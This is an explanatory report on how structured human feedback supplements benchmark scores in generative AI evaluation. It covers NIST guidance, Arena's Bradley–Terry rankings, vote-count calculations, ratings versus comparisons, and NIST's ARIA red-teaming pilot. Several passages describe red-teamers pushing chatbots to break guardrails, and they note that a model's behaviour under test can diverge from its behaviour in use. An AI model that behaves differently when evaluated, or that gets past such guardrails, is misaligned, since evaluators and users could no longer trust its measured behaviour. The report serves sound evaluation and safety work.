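# Structured human feedback in the evaluation of generative AI, and its limits

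## What is structured human feedback, and why is it added to benchmark scores?

Structured human feedback is a way of evaluating AI systems in which a developer, public body or independent evaluator collects people's judgments or reports under a set procedure. The procedure specifies whom to ask, what those people do and how to record their answers. Some procedures have people vote between two answers to the same prompt. Others have specialists mark errors in an answer, or have ordinary users work with a product for several weeks and report what happened. The systems are mostly generative models, which learn patterns from a large body of data and produce new text, images, sound or code that resembles it. Evaluators usually read the human results alongside the model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run on the model automatically.

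Suppose a tenant who is two months behind on her rent asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord. She wants to stay in the flat and pay off the debt in instalments. A good letter might be brief and apologetic, set out a payment schedule, or firmly mention what the law requires before an eviction. The best choice depends on the landlord, their relationship so far and how the tenant likes to sound, and most of that is missing from the prompt. So nobody can write the correct letter in advance and have a program check the model's answer against it.

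A program can still compare an answer with a reference text. ROUGE, a common metric, counts the words and phrases the two share, and BERTScore, another, estimates how close they are in meaning. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, object that both reward resemblance to the reference and neither establishes that an answer is correct. A letter that followed the reference almost word for word but got the size of the debt wrong would score well on both. A program could also verify the sum or count the words, but the tenant could easily check those herself.

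### What benchmark scores leave out

Many benchmark designers avoid the problem by fixing the format of the answer. In multiple-choice tests such as MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a large set of exam-style questions), the scoring program often takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model then doesn't have to write anything. This method takes few resources and is easy to reproduce, but El Filali and Bedar warn that it can overstate the ability of a model that suits the format. For example, a model that reliably picks the best of four opening sentences for the tenant may still write her a poor letter.

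Scores also change with the wording and layout of the prompt. Developers train chat models on conversations in a particular format, and a model can fail badly when an evaluator gives it questions as raw text instead. Spacing alone can matter. El Filali and Bedar relay reports of large shifts from such details but ran no tests themselves. Human evaluation has the same problem when all the raters judge answers to one prompt, because they learn little about how the model would handle a rephrasing. It helps when participants write their own prompts, as they would at home.

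Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. They are often on the public internet, where developers gather that data, and a model that saw a question in training can recall the answer instead of working it out. This happened even with SWE-bench, a well-designed benchmark that asks models to fix real bugs programmers had reported on GitHub. El Filali and Bedar hold it up as a benchmark built on natural work. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Benchmarks can become less useful even without leaks. The best models have more or less solved MMLU, so it is little use for telling them apart, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*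 (2025) describes a field that builds static benchmarks expecting them to be much less useful within months.

The hardest gap to close is between what a benchmark tests and how people use the system. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, proposes asking of any benchmark whether a system that solved it would make a person more productive. For many benchmarks, the answer is no. Some medical benchmarks, for example, use multiple-choice questions, but few patients give their doctor a list of possible answers. A professional licensing exam looks more serious, but its designers built it for humans. A person who passes has usually shown other abilities that the exam didn't need to test, and we can't assume that a model that passes has them too.

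### NIST's definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same complaint about exams, and about laboratory testing generally, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). This guidance document, published that July and known as the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), accompanies a broader framework for managing AI risks. In Appendix A.1.5, NIST says organisations can use "structured public feedback" to evaluate whether a generative system performs as intended and "to calibrate and verify traditional measurement methods".

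NIST gives examples of structured human feedback under three headings, but the list is not exhaustive. Participatory engagement means asking civil society groups, affected communities and users for their views through focus groups, small user studies and surveys. It tends to be the least structured of the three methods, and organisations mostly use it early in development. Field testing examines how people interpret and use a system's output, and what they do next, in settings that simulate real deployment. With enough participants, a field test can provide an estimate of how likely a given harm or benefit is. In AI red-teaming, people probe a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. NIST has since tried field testing and red-teaming in a pilot called ARIA (NIST, 2025).

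Pairwise votes and expert marking are not named among NIST's three examples, but they fit the definition, so this report also counts them as structured human feedback.

The second purpose, calibrating and verifying, is less obvious. Verifying a benchmark means checking that it measures what it should, for example that models with higher scores also write letters that tenants and housing advisers find better. Calibrating it means working out what a given score means in practice. Suppose an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, gives a letter 8 out of 10. That score means little until advisers have read a sample of letters with the same score and found that they would send, say, six in ten of them unchanged. El Filali and Bedar say that expert judgment is used mainly for calibration and verification in practice, because experts are too slow and too expensive to grade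 everything. Both uses assume that the human answers are sounder than the benchmark scores. NIST's appendix names the task but gives no procedure for it, or for deciding which to believe when people and the benchmark disagree.

Use of the profile has always been voluntary. NIST wrote it under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still lists the profile and includes a notice that NIST is revising the parent framework. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) supplements the profile without replacing it. The draft, which was open for comment until October 6, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments of real-world impact to suit their own needs.

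Texas has still given the profile some legal weight. The state's AI provisions, in effect from January 1, 2026 according to the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, allow the attorney general to seek penalties. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes a defence for organisations that "substantially" comply with the most recent version of the profile or with another recognised framework. Another defence covers organisations that discover a violation through their own testing, including red-teaming. A company in Texas therefore has a reason to follow the profile, but no duty to. The European Union's AI Act also leaves the methods open. It requires developers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but El Filali and Bedar note that it gives little detail on what those protocols should contain.

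### What makes feedback structured

Companies receive a lot of unstructured human feedback, such as complaints, reviews and casual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. To draw conclusions from feedback, an evaluator has to decide four things in advance.

Feedback depends partly on who gives it. For the tenant's letter, the evaluator could ask tenants, housing lawyers, landlords or paid workers with no stake in the matter, and should expect different answers from each group. NIST similarly links the quality of red-teaming to the team's background and expertise.

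What the raters see can also vary. They may read one letter or two, with or without the model's name, and may or may not be allowed to look up the law. Raters need to see the whole conversation, not just the letter, to notice that the model never asked how much the tenant could afford each month.

The evaluator also chooses the form of the answer, and each form keeps some information and discards the rest.

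| Form | What a rater does with the letter | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives it 5 out of 7 | A mark for each letter by itself, though some raters are stricter than others |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks it over another letter, or declares a tie | An order between two letters, both of which may be bad |
| Marked errors | Underlines a wrong notice period | The number and place of the faults, and nothing about a letter that is correct but cold |
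| Written criteria | Answers "Does it state the sum owed?" with yes or no | Answers that are easy to compare, and silence on whatever the criteria omit |
| Free comment | Writes that the landlord will take the second paragraph as a threat | Reasons that nobody thought to ask about, which someone must sort before counting them |

The form of the feedback limits which calculations are valid. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) treats evaluation as measurement on four kinds of scale: nominal (unordered categories), ordinal (an order), interval (equal steps) and ratio (equal steps and a true zero). A pairwise comparison is ordinal, so it shows which response the rater ranked higher but not by how much. Evaluators routinely average ratings as if they were on an interval scale, but nobody has established that raters treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal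 to the step from 6 to 7. Error counts have a true zero, but they give a misplaced comma the same weight as a wrong sum.

The last element is the method for combining raters' answers. An average treats each rater's mark as equally informative, and a majority vote discards the minority's answers. Public voting sites, where any visitor can compare two models' answers, use a statistical model to turn votes into a ranking. Averaging would be a mistake in red-teaming, because a prompt that reliably makes the system give dangerous advice matters even if only one of two hundred participants finds it.

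### Preferences, judgments and outcomes

Raters' answers can look alike on a spreadsheet even when they answer quite different questions. "I would rather send the second letter" expresses the rater's preference, so no outside record could show it to be wrong. "The second letter gives the correct notice period" is a judgment of fact, and the rater may be mistaken, since the law sets the notice period. Whether the landlord accepted the payment plan and whether the tenant still lives in the flat six months later are outcomes, which an evaluator establishes by following up, regardless of what anyone thought of the letter.

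The three can easily differ. The tenant may prefer a warm, confident letter that misstates her rights, and the landlord may reject it. El Filali and Bedar say that crowd votes capture perceived quality and may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones. They also say that "helpfulness" scores often record whether a response *seems* helpful, with no check that it was right or that the task got done. Part of the problem is that the question is ambiguous. A rater asked which of two letters is "more helpful" could be reporting a taste, judging the content or predicting the landlord's reaction, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the vote.

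Outcomes are hard to use as the only measure because they take months to arrive and have many causes. A landlord who agrees might have agreed to any letter. To credit the model, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar tenants who wrote without it, preferably assigned at random. This is why NIST counts randomised experiments as a kind of field test. Asking the tenant afterwards whether the letter helped is quicker, but her reply is again a judgment, and she does not know what would have happened otherwise.

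### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose ten housing advisers mark fifty letters from 1 to 7 for how persuasive a landlord would find them, and mark the same letters again a month later. If the marks barely change, they are reliable. But if the advisers unknowingly gave higher marks to longer letters, while landlords stop reading after the first paragraph, the marks would be just as reliable but a poor measure of persuasiveness.

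Ratings must be repeatable to measure anything well, but repeatable ratings can still be wrong. Adding raters reduces random variation because independent errors tend to cancel in an average. It does not reduce a bias that all the raters share. For example, if every adviser favors long letters, averaging the ratings of fifty advisers instead of ten will not remove that bias.

The main strength of a multiple-choice benchmark is reliability, provided the evaluator keeps the prompt format fixed, and most doubts about it concern validity. Human feedback is often the reverse, because people are inconsistent but an evaluator can ask them about something much closer to the real task. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* calls for both consistency and external validity, the degree to which a result carries over to other settings. For example, the advisers might be right about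 landlords in their own city but wrong about those in the next one.

### Evaluating a model and training it

Developers also use human feedback to build models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate model to predict which answer they would pick. The developer then adjusts the model being built so that its answers score well on that prediction. An evaluation can use the same comparisons, but only to measure a finished model.

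Using feedback for training affects its use in evaluation, and the reverse is also true. Suppose the developer's raters and the evaluator's raters both prefer reassuring letters. Training makes the letters more reassuring, and the evaluation then records an improvement, though landlords respond as they always did. The evaluator's raters have mostly confirmed that the training produced the kind of letter it was meant to. Evaluation affects training when red-teamers give the developer a list of prompts that made a model fail and the developer trains on them. Those prompts will probably stop causing failures, but they are also no longer much use as a test, since closely related failures may remain. Even a developer who trains on no evaluation data can tune a model to the evaluation by trying thirty versions and releasing the one the raters liked best.

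In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser (2026) regards this as a structural weakness of all AI evaluation, including benchmarks and red-teaming. Evaluators and developers work under the same competitive pressures, developers learn what evaluators look for, and a model's behaviour under test can diverge from its behaviour in use. Evaluators can slow this divergence by keeping some prompts secret and recruiting raters who had no part in the training. But new raters with the same tastes as the old ones will not help much, and an evaluator who wants to know whether the letters work will eventually have to ask landlords.

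## How are votes turned into a ranking, and how many are needed?

The best-known ranking of AI models by pairwise votes is on Arena, a website where anyone can ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its main text leaderboard, using 9,241,799 votes.

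### One vote on Arena

Suppose the tenant types her request into Arena's Battle Mode. The site sends it to two models and shows her both letters, hiding the models' names so that a company's reputation can't sway her. She can ask both models follow-up questions before she votes. After she votes, the names appear, and the site draws new models for her next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and neither do votes in the mode where users pick the models.

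Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, at least one model in each battle is publicly available, while the other may be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under a codename. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can show new or leading ones more often. Arena lists a model only after the model has received at least 1,000 votes.

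Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the votes from those battles too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Arena discards some votes, for example when an answer reveals which model wrote it or when a user's voting pattern looks arbitrary.

### Why not simply count wins?

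A model's share of votes won depends on its opponents. In an imaginary example, model A wins 64 of 100 battles against model B, and B wins 228 of 300 against model C. A and C never meet.

| Model | Battles | Wins | Win rate | Bradley–Terry score, with B set at 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64 | 64% | 1,500 |
| B | 400 | 264 | 66% | 1,400 |
| C | 300 | 72 | 24% | 1,200 |

B has the best win rate, although it lost to A by almost two to one. Three quarters of its battles were against C, which nearly any model could beat.

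The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each competitor one strength, β, and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B)))

Equal strengths give 50%. Arena stretches the strengths onto a scale like that of chess ratings, where the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

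For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so the predicted win rate is 1/1.562, or 64%. The lead can also be calculated from the results, as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. A's 64 wins and 36 losses against B give A a lead of 100 points, and B's 228 wins and 72 losses against C give B a lead of 200. A is therefore 300 points ahead of C, and the model predicts that A would win about 85% of battles against C. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 1,000 points to every score would change none of them.

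Real votes rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If A and C had also met, and A had won only 70% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three results. The program therefore looks for the scores that make the whole set of votes most probable. This is a logistic regression in which each vote is a row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and a record of which one won. Arena also reweights the battles so that the models it shows most often don't have an outsized influence on the scores.

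Arena used to call its scores Elo ratings, after the chess system. Elo updates both players' ratings after every game, so recent games count for more and the final ratings depend on the order of play. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that the Bradley–Terry model weighs all votes equally, whatever their order. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) says that Elo-style ratings can follow a competitor that improves over time but never settle on fixed values. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between battles the way a chess player does, so ratings that settle are more useful here.

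### Taking out length and formatting

Voters tend to favour long, well-formatted answers, and a developer could climb the ranking on that alone. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the team behind the site added style to the regression, much as if length were a competitor with its own score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(A) − β(B) + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, the team divided the difference in the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. They then scaled the result so that z = 1 means a gap of one standard deviation.

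The fitted γ for length was 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%, of votes, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale. Formatting mattered much less. The largest formatting coefficient, for lists, was 0.031, which would raise a 50% share of votes to 50.8%.

Controlling for style changed some models' ranks substantially. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On a leaderboard with style control, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of votes only when the two answers are similar in style.

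It is harder to say whether the corrected ranking is right, because the team had only observational data and LMSYS concedes that length may go along with quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write more and also be right more often, and the correction would then take away some of the credit it earned. When the team left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, which shows how easily one feature can stand in for another. Settling the matter would take an experiment that varied length at random while holding the content fixed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

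Arena has since used the same method on other biases. In the battles it makes out of ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier turns of the chat came from a model by the same company. Since May 2026, the regression has included a term for each bias.

### What the model assumes

The formula gives each model a single strength, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will beat C by more than either of those margins. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* reports that people's choices often don't follow this pattern. Suppose A beats B with 60% of votes, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%. The formula fits these votes best by giving all three models the same score, which predicts 50% for every pairing even though each vote split 60–40.

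A single strength also averages over everything people ask. A model that writes code well and letters badly may score the same as one that does the reverse, so the score doesn't help the tenant choose between them. Arena's separate rankings by subject partly address this.

The model also treats votes as independent. Fifty votes from one person who prefers bullet points contain less information than fifty votes from fifty people, but the regression weights them equally unless someone adjusts it.

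The battles must also connect the models. If one group of models had only ever faced each other, there would be no way to rank that group against the rest. A model that had won every battle would also be a problem, because a higher score would always fit its record better, so its estimated score would rise without limit. Two models can be compared without having met, as long as battles with other models link them. This helps because most pairs have few votes. A set of 140,000 votes that Arena has released covers more than 1,200 pairs of models, or fewer than 120 votes per pair on average. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) searched those votes for a large group in which every model had met every other, and ended up with 46 models.

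### How firm is a rank?

Another million votes would give slightly different results, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If the model's assumptions hold, intervals computed this way contain the true score about 95 times in 100.

Arena turns the intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above its own lower end. Suppose A's interval runs from 1,514 to 1,526, B's from 1,504 to 1,516, and C's from 1,490 to 1,500. A's and B's intervals overlap, so either model could be first and Arena treats them as tied. C's interval lies below both, so C is third.

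This rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a difference between the scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 10-point gap between A and B is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is enough for a direct test to tell them apart.

The width of an interval depends mainly on the number of votes. For a new model with the minimum of 1,000 votes, the formula gives an interval of roughly 22 points either way, even in the best case, where all its opponents are about as strong as it is and Arena knows their scores exactly. On November 22, 2026, the fifteen leading models all scored between 1,493 and 1,527, so a new model with 1,000 votes and a score of 1,510 could belong anywhere among them. A model near the top therefore needs more than the minimum, and Arena says it typically waits for more votes.

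A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw, not a bias that Arena's voters share.

### How many votes does a comparison need?

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B and has n votes after discarding ties. If the models are equally good, A's share of the votes should be close to 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 5 percentage points for 100 votes. By convention, the evaluator reports a difference only when A's share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. This is called the 5% significance level because, if the models were equally good, a share that far from 50% would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

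Now suppose A really is better, and its true share is 50% plus a preference margin δ. The evaluator would like a 90% chance of detecting this, known as 90% power. For that, the true share has to lie another 1.282 standard errors beyond the threshold. So δ must equal 3.242/(2√n), and solving for n gives

n = 3.242² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes.

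| Lead on Arena's scale | Share of votes | Margin δ | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 0.140 | about 134 |
| 42 points | 56.0% | 0.060 | about 731 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 0.029 | about 3,200 |
| 7 points | 51.0% | 0.010 | about 26,000 |
| 1 point | 50.1% | 0.0014 | about 1.3 million |

The last two rows of the table are gaps from real leaderboards. On November 22, first and second place on the text leaderboard were 7 points apart. In the software category, Arena (2026) put first and second place 1 point apart, after 3,086,586 votes spread over all 427 models. Arena estimates two models' scores from their results against shared opponents as well as their direct battles, so the table is only a rough guide to its rankings. The table applies directly when an evaluator compares only two models.

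The 56% row is the worked example in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026). An evaluator collects 50 votes as a pilot, one model gets 56% of them, and the formula gives a required sample of 731 votes. Lee suggests pilots of 30 to 100 votes to find out whether a full study is feasible. Pilots this small can't do much more than that, because with 50 votes the 95% interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true share were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 52%, the study would need about 6,600.

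One extra standard deviation of length produced the same 56% share in the 2024 Arena votes. A careful study with about 700 votes and no style control could therefore mistake a merely wordier model for a better one.

Ties further increase the number of votes needed. Lee found a median tie rate of 21% among Arena pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less. At that rate, getting 731 decisive votes requires collecting more than 900.

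### How common are close contests?

Lee analysed public data on chat, images and code to see how often so many votes are needed. Lee counted a pair as a near-tie if the favourite won at most 60% of decisive votes, a margin of 0.10 or less. A 60% share corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale.

| Data | What Lee compared | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (chat) | 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each | 6 (17.6%) |
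| Pick-a-Pic (images) | 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models, with at least 10 decisive votes each | 710 (14.2%) |
| BigCodeArena (code that voters can run) | 66 pairs of models with at least 10 decisive votes each | 27 (41%) |

The typical near-tie in chat had a margin of 0.072 and needed about 500 votes, compared with more than a thousand in images and code. Letting voters run the code didn't widen the margins, perhaps because they also cared about how an application looked and how readable its code was.

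These shares are rough, because six pairs out of 34 is a small count and the figures for images and code are based on much less evidence per pair. When two equal models get only ten votes, the result will be 7–3 or more lopsided about a third of the time, which looks like a clear win for one of them. Lee also writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins, but the chat data don't support this. The median margin there was 0.32, which 26 votes would be enough to detect.

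The problem is concentrated in comparisons between leading models, which are the ones people most want settled. The difference between a leading model and one released three years ago is clear without a study. But the gap between any two of the fifteen leading models on Arena's November leaderboard was at most 34 points, so every one of those pairings would be a near-tie by Lee's definition.

### Can an evaluator get by with fewer votes?

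One idea is to collect votes on the prompts that best separate the models. To see when this could work, Lee measures the information in a vote by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a coin toss, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small margin δ, the divergence is about 2δ², so a vote on prompts with a margin of 0.20 carries about a hundred times as much information as a vote on prompts with a margin of 0.02. The information adds up across votes, and the total determines whether any test can detect the difference between the models.

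An evaluator who knew which prompts had the large margins would need far fewer votes, but usually nobody knows this. Lee proves that in the worst case no plan beats giving each kind of prompt votes in proportion to how common it is by more than a constant factor. Any plan that neglects some kind of prompt will fail if that is where the models differ.

The alternative is to screen prompts by collecting a few votes on every kind, then to collect the remaining votes only on the most revealing 10–30%. This helps only when the difference between the models is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. Lee replayed old votes to find out how often that happens. In the Arena data, sorted into broad types such as language, screening did not help on average and sometimes made a difference less likely to be detected, because it used up votes. On MT-Bench, a set of fixed questions, it raised the average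 chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. That gain is real but of little use, since the study would still miss the difference more than nine times in ten.

Lee's theorem concerns the choice of prompts for one pair of models. Someone ranking many models can also choose which pairs to show, and stop collecting votes on pairs whose winner is already clear. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an algorithm that actively picks pairs.

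Another way to reduce the number of votes needed is to get more comparisons from each one. On K-Sort Arena, a site for image and video models, a voter ranks four outputs at once, which implies six pairwise results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *K-Sort Eval*, count 1,800 such votes on images as more than 10,800 comparisons. But the six results come from one person looking at one prompt, so they are worth less than six independent votes. It also helps that a person can take in four pictures at a glance, whereas four pieces of writing would take longer to compare.

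Lee's more promising suggestion is to use fixed, hand-picked prompts. When users ask whatever they like, model A may win on code and model B on letters, so their leads partly cancel out in the overall share of votes. On a narrower set of tasks, where one model wins more consistently, the margin is wider and fewer votes are needed to detect it. For pairs of models that appeared in both datasets, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. With 100 votes per pair, differences were also easier to distinguish from chance on MT-Bench.

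Other figures in the same paper fit this explanation less well. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, so the hand-picked questions did not consistently produce larger margins, though there were only 15 MT-Bench pairs. The explanation is sound, but how much an evaluator gains will depend on the prompts. Hand-picking prompts also narrows the question the study can answer. An evaluator who tests two models only on letters about rent will learn sooner which one writes them better, but will learn nothing about how the models handle tenants' other requests.

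### When votes are not independent

All these totals assume independent votes. Lee also calculates the number needed under a deliberately harsh model in which every pair of votes is slightly correlated. At a margin of 0.05, about 1,050 independent votes are enough. A correlation of 0.0001 raises that to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

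Lee found no sign of such correlation among votes on the same prompt in the Arena data, which is unsurprising because almost every vote was on a different prompt. The check would not detect the effect of one person voting many times, or of a taste that most voters share.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose model A is truly 20 points better than model B, which means it wins 52.9% of votes on average. If an evaluator collects 500 votes, the chance of a significant result is only about 25%, so about three such studies in four would miss the difference. A study that did find it would overstate A's share, because with 500 votes a result is significant only if the favourite gets at least 54.4%.

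Evaluators can avoid the first mistake by reporting the smallest margin their study could detect. A study with 500 votes has at least 90% power to detect a margin of 0.073 (a vote share of about 57%) or more. Lee argues that without such a calculation, a study is not reliable evidence for or against an improvement.

Showing that two models are about equal takes a different test. The evaluator decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 2 percentage points, and then checks that the whole confidence interval lies between 48% and 52%. For a 95% interval, that takes at least 2,400 votes, even if the result is exactly 50%. A company that wants to replace a model with a cheaper one "of equal quality" needs this test but will rarely have enough votes for it.

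### Would ratings be better?

Rating letters individually seems to take less work than comparing them in pairs, since fifty letters need fifty ratings from each rater but form 1,225 possible pairs. However, some raters are stricter than others.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with pairwise comparisons, using the same experts and paintings for both. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as brushwork and composition. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of 15 groups, and their agreement was still higher when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each method. In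 the main study, however, the researchers collected 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, about twelve times as many judgments for comparisons. How far the result applies to chatbot answers is an open question.

Rating answers and choosing between them can also produce different winners. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the same annotators did both. Bansal and his co-authors converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s made a tie. The converted ratings disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons.

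That number makes the conflict look worse than it is. Someone who gives two letters a 6 may still slightly prefer one, and the study counts this as a disagreement. All the answers also came from one small model, so many pairs were close. But some of the conflict arose because people looked at different qualities in the two tasks. They sometimes rated the denser answer higher, then chose the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side.

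Whether people rated answers or compared them also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each wrote several answers and used a learned scorer to pick the best. One scorer was trained on ratings and the other on pairwise comparisons. When people judged by comparing answers, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained system improved by 4 points and the rating-trained system by 5. That one-point gap is too small to call a reversal, but a developer who saw only the comparisons would have picked a clear winner that the ratings did not support.

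Raters' opinions are not fixed, whether they compare answers or score them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a person who scored the same answer to the same question 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

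This inconsistency increases the number of votes an evaluator needs. Suppose each rater has a settled preference but picks the other answer by accident one time in five. Two sessions would then agree 68% of the time, as they did in the repeat test. The accidents would shrink every margin to 60% of its true size, so the evaluator would need 2.8 times as many votes as with raters who made no mistakes.

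An evaluator who can collect both comparisons and ratings can combine them. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings from the comparisons, and set what a 2 or a 4 meant using a few paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed. Two ways of computing the scores gave nearly identical results with these fixed points but diverged without them. For the tenant's letters, housing advisers could compare most of the letters in pairs and rate only a few, including one that all of them would send and one that none of them would. The ranking would then also show where the acceptable letters begin.

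## How do field tests, red-teaming exercises and public consultations work?

Evaluators use field tests to see how the tenant would use a chatbot over a whole evening, red-teaming to see what a determined stranger could get out of it, and consultations to learn what tenants think it should refuse to do. A company with a released product can also experiment on its own users. Votes and ratings don't show these things, because they record what people think of an answer.

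NIST's ARIA pilot used both field testing and red-teaming. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to NIST's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

### Three tasks, tested in three ways

Each application was a chatbot for at least one of three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals, or planning travel (which NIST called Pathfinder). NIST tested the chatbots at three levels: field testing, red-teaming and preset prompts. The preset prompts are meant to confirm what a developer claims, according to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024).

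| Scenario | A preset prompt | What red-teamers tried to get | What field testers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | The plot of *Friends*, with no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22 | A spoiler, or a refusal to share harmless information | Information about a series they hadn't finished |
| Meal Planner | Hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease | A recipe with a forbidden ingredient | A meal that fitted their own diet |
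| Pathfinder | A weekend trip to Baltimore by public transport | False travel information, stated with confidence | A plan for a trip of their own |

NIST deliberately made the tasks harmless so that it could invite the public to attack a system without anyone producing dangerous material. A spoiler stands in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, a forbidden ingredient for the risks of personalisation, and an invented landmark for any confidently stated falsehood. But developers presumably work much harder to stop a model giving out dangerous information than to stop it revealing the ending of *Friends*, so a chatbot that leaks spoilers may still be good at withholding more sensitive information.

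NIST calls the rules guardrails. An application can break one by releasing information it should withhold or by withholding information it may share. Another preset prompt asked about Chandler's love interests in *Friends*. He and Monica get together just after the episode that the first prompt set as the limit, so a full answer would break the rule. Refusing to discuss his earlier girlfriends would also break it.

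### What NIST recorded

Before each task, field testers chatted with an application about any topic they liked. They then worked on the task, sending as many messages as they wanted, until they felt they had the information they needed. Afterwards they rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate. They also used four-point scales to say whether they trusted the application and whether it had broken the rule for that task. NIST also asked how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip.

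Red-teamers filled in a different form, reporting how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks took and how often they could tell that they had succeeded. The last answer affects how far to trust the reported number of successes, because a red-teamer who can't tell whether a bus route exists can't count successes accurately.

Seven annotators then labelled the transcripts of 508 dialogues. Four of them made 964 judgments about risk. The other categories had two annotators each, and some had far fewer judgments, with only 65 on content quality.

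One of the risk questions was whether the application had violated a guardrail. According to NIST, the annotators first answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. They couldn't decide in 111 cases, and in another 223 the question didn't apply because of their answer to an earlier one. NIST then calibrated the labels, which in annotation generally means getting different people to apply a question in the same way. After calibration, the count was 49 yes and 218 no.

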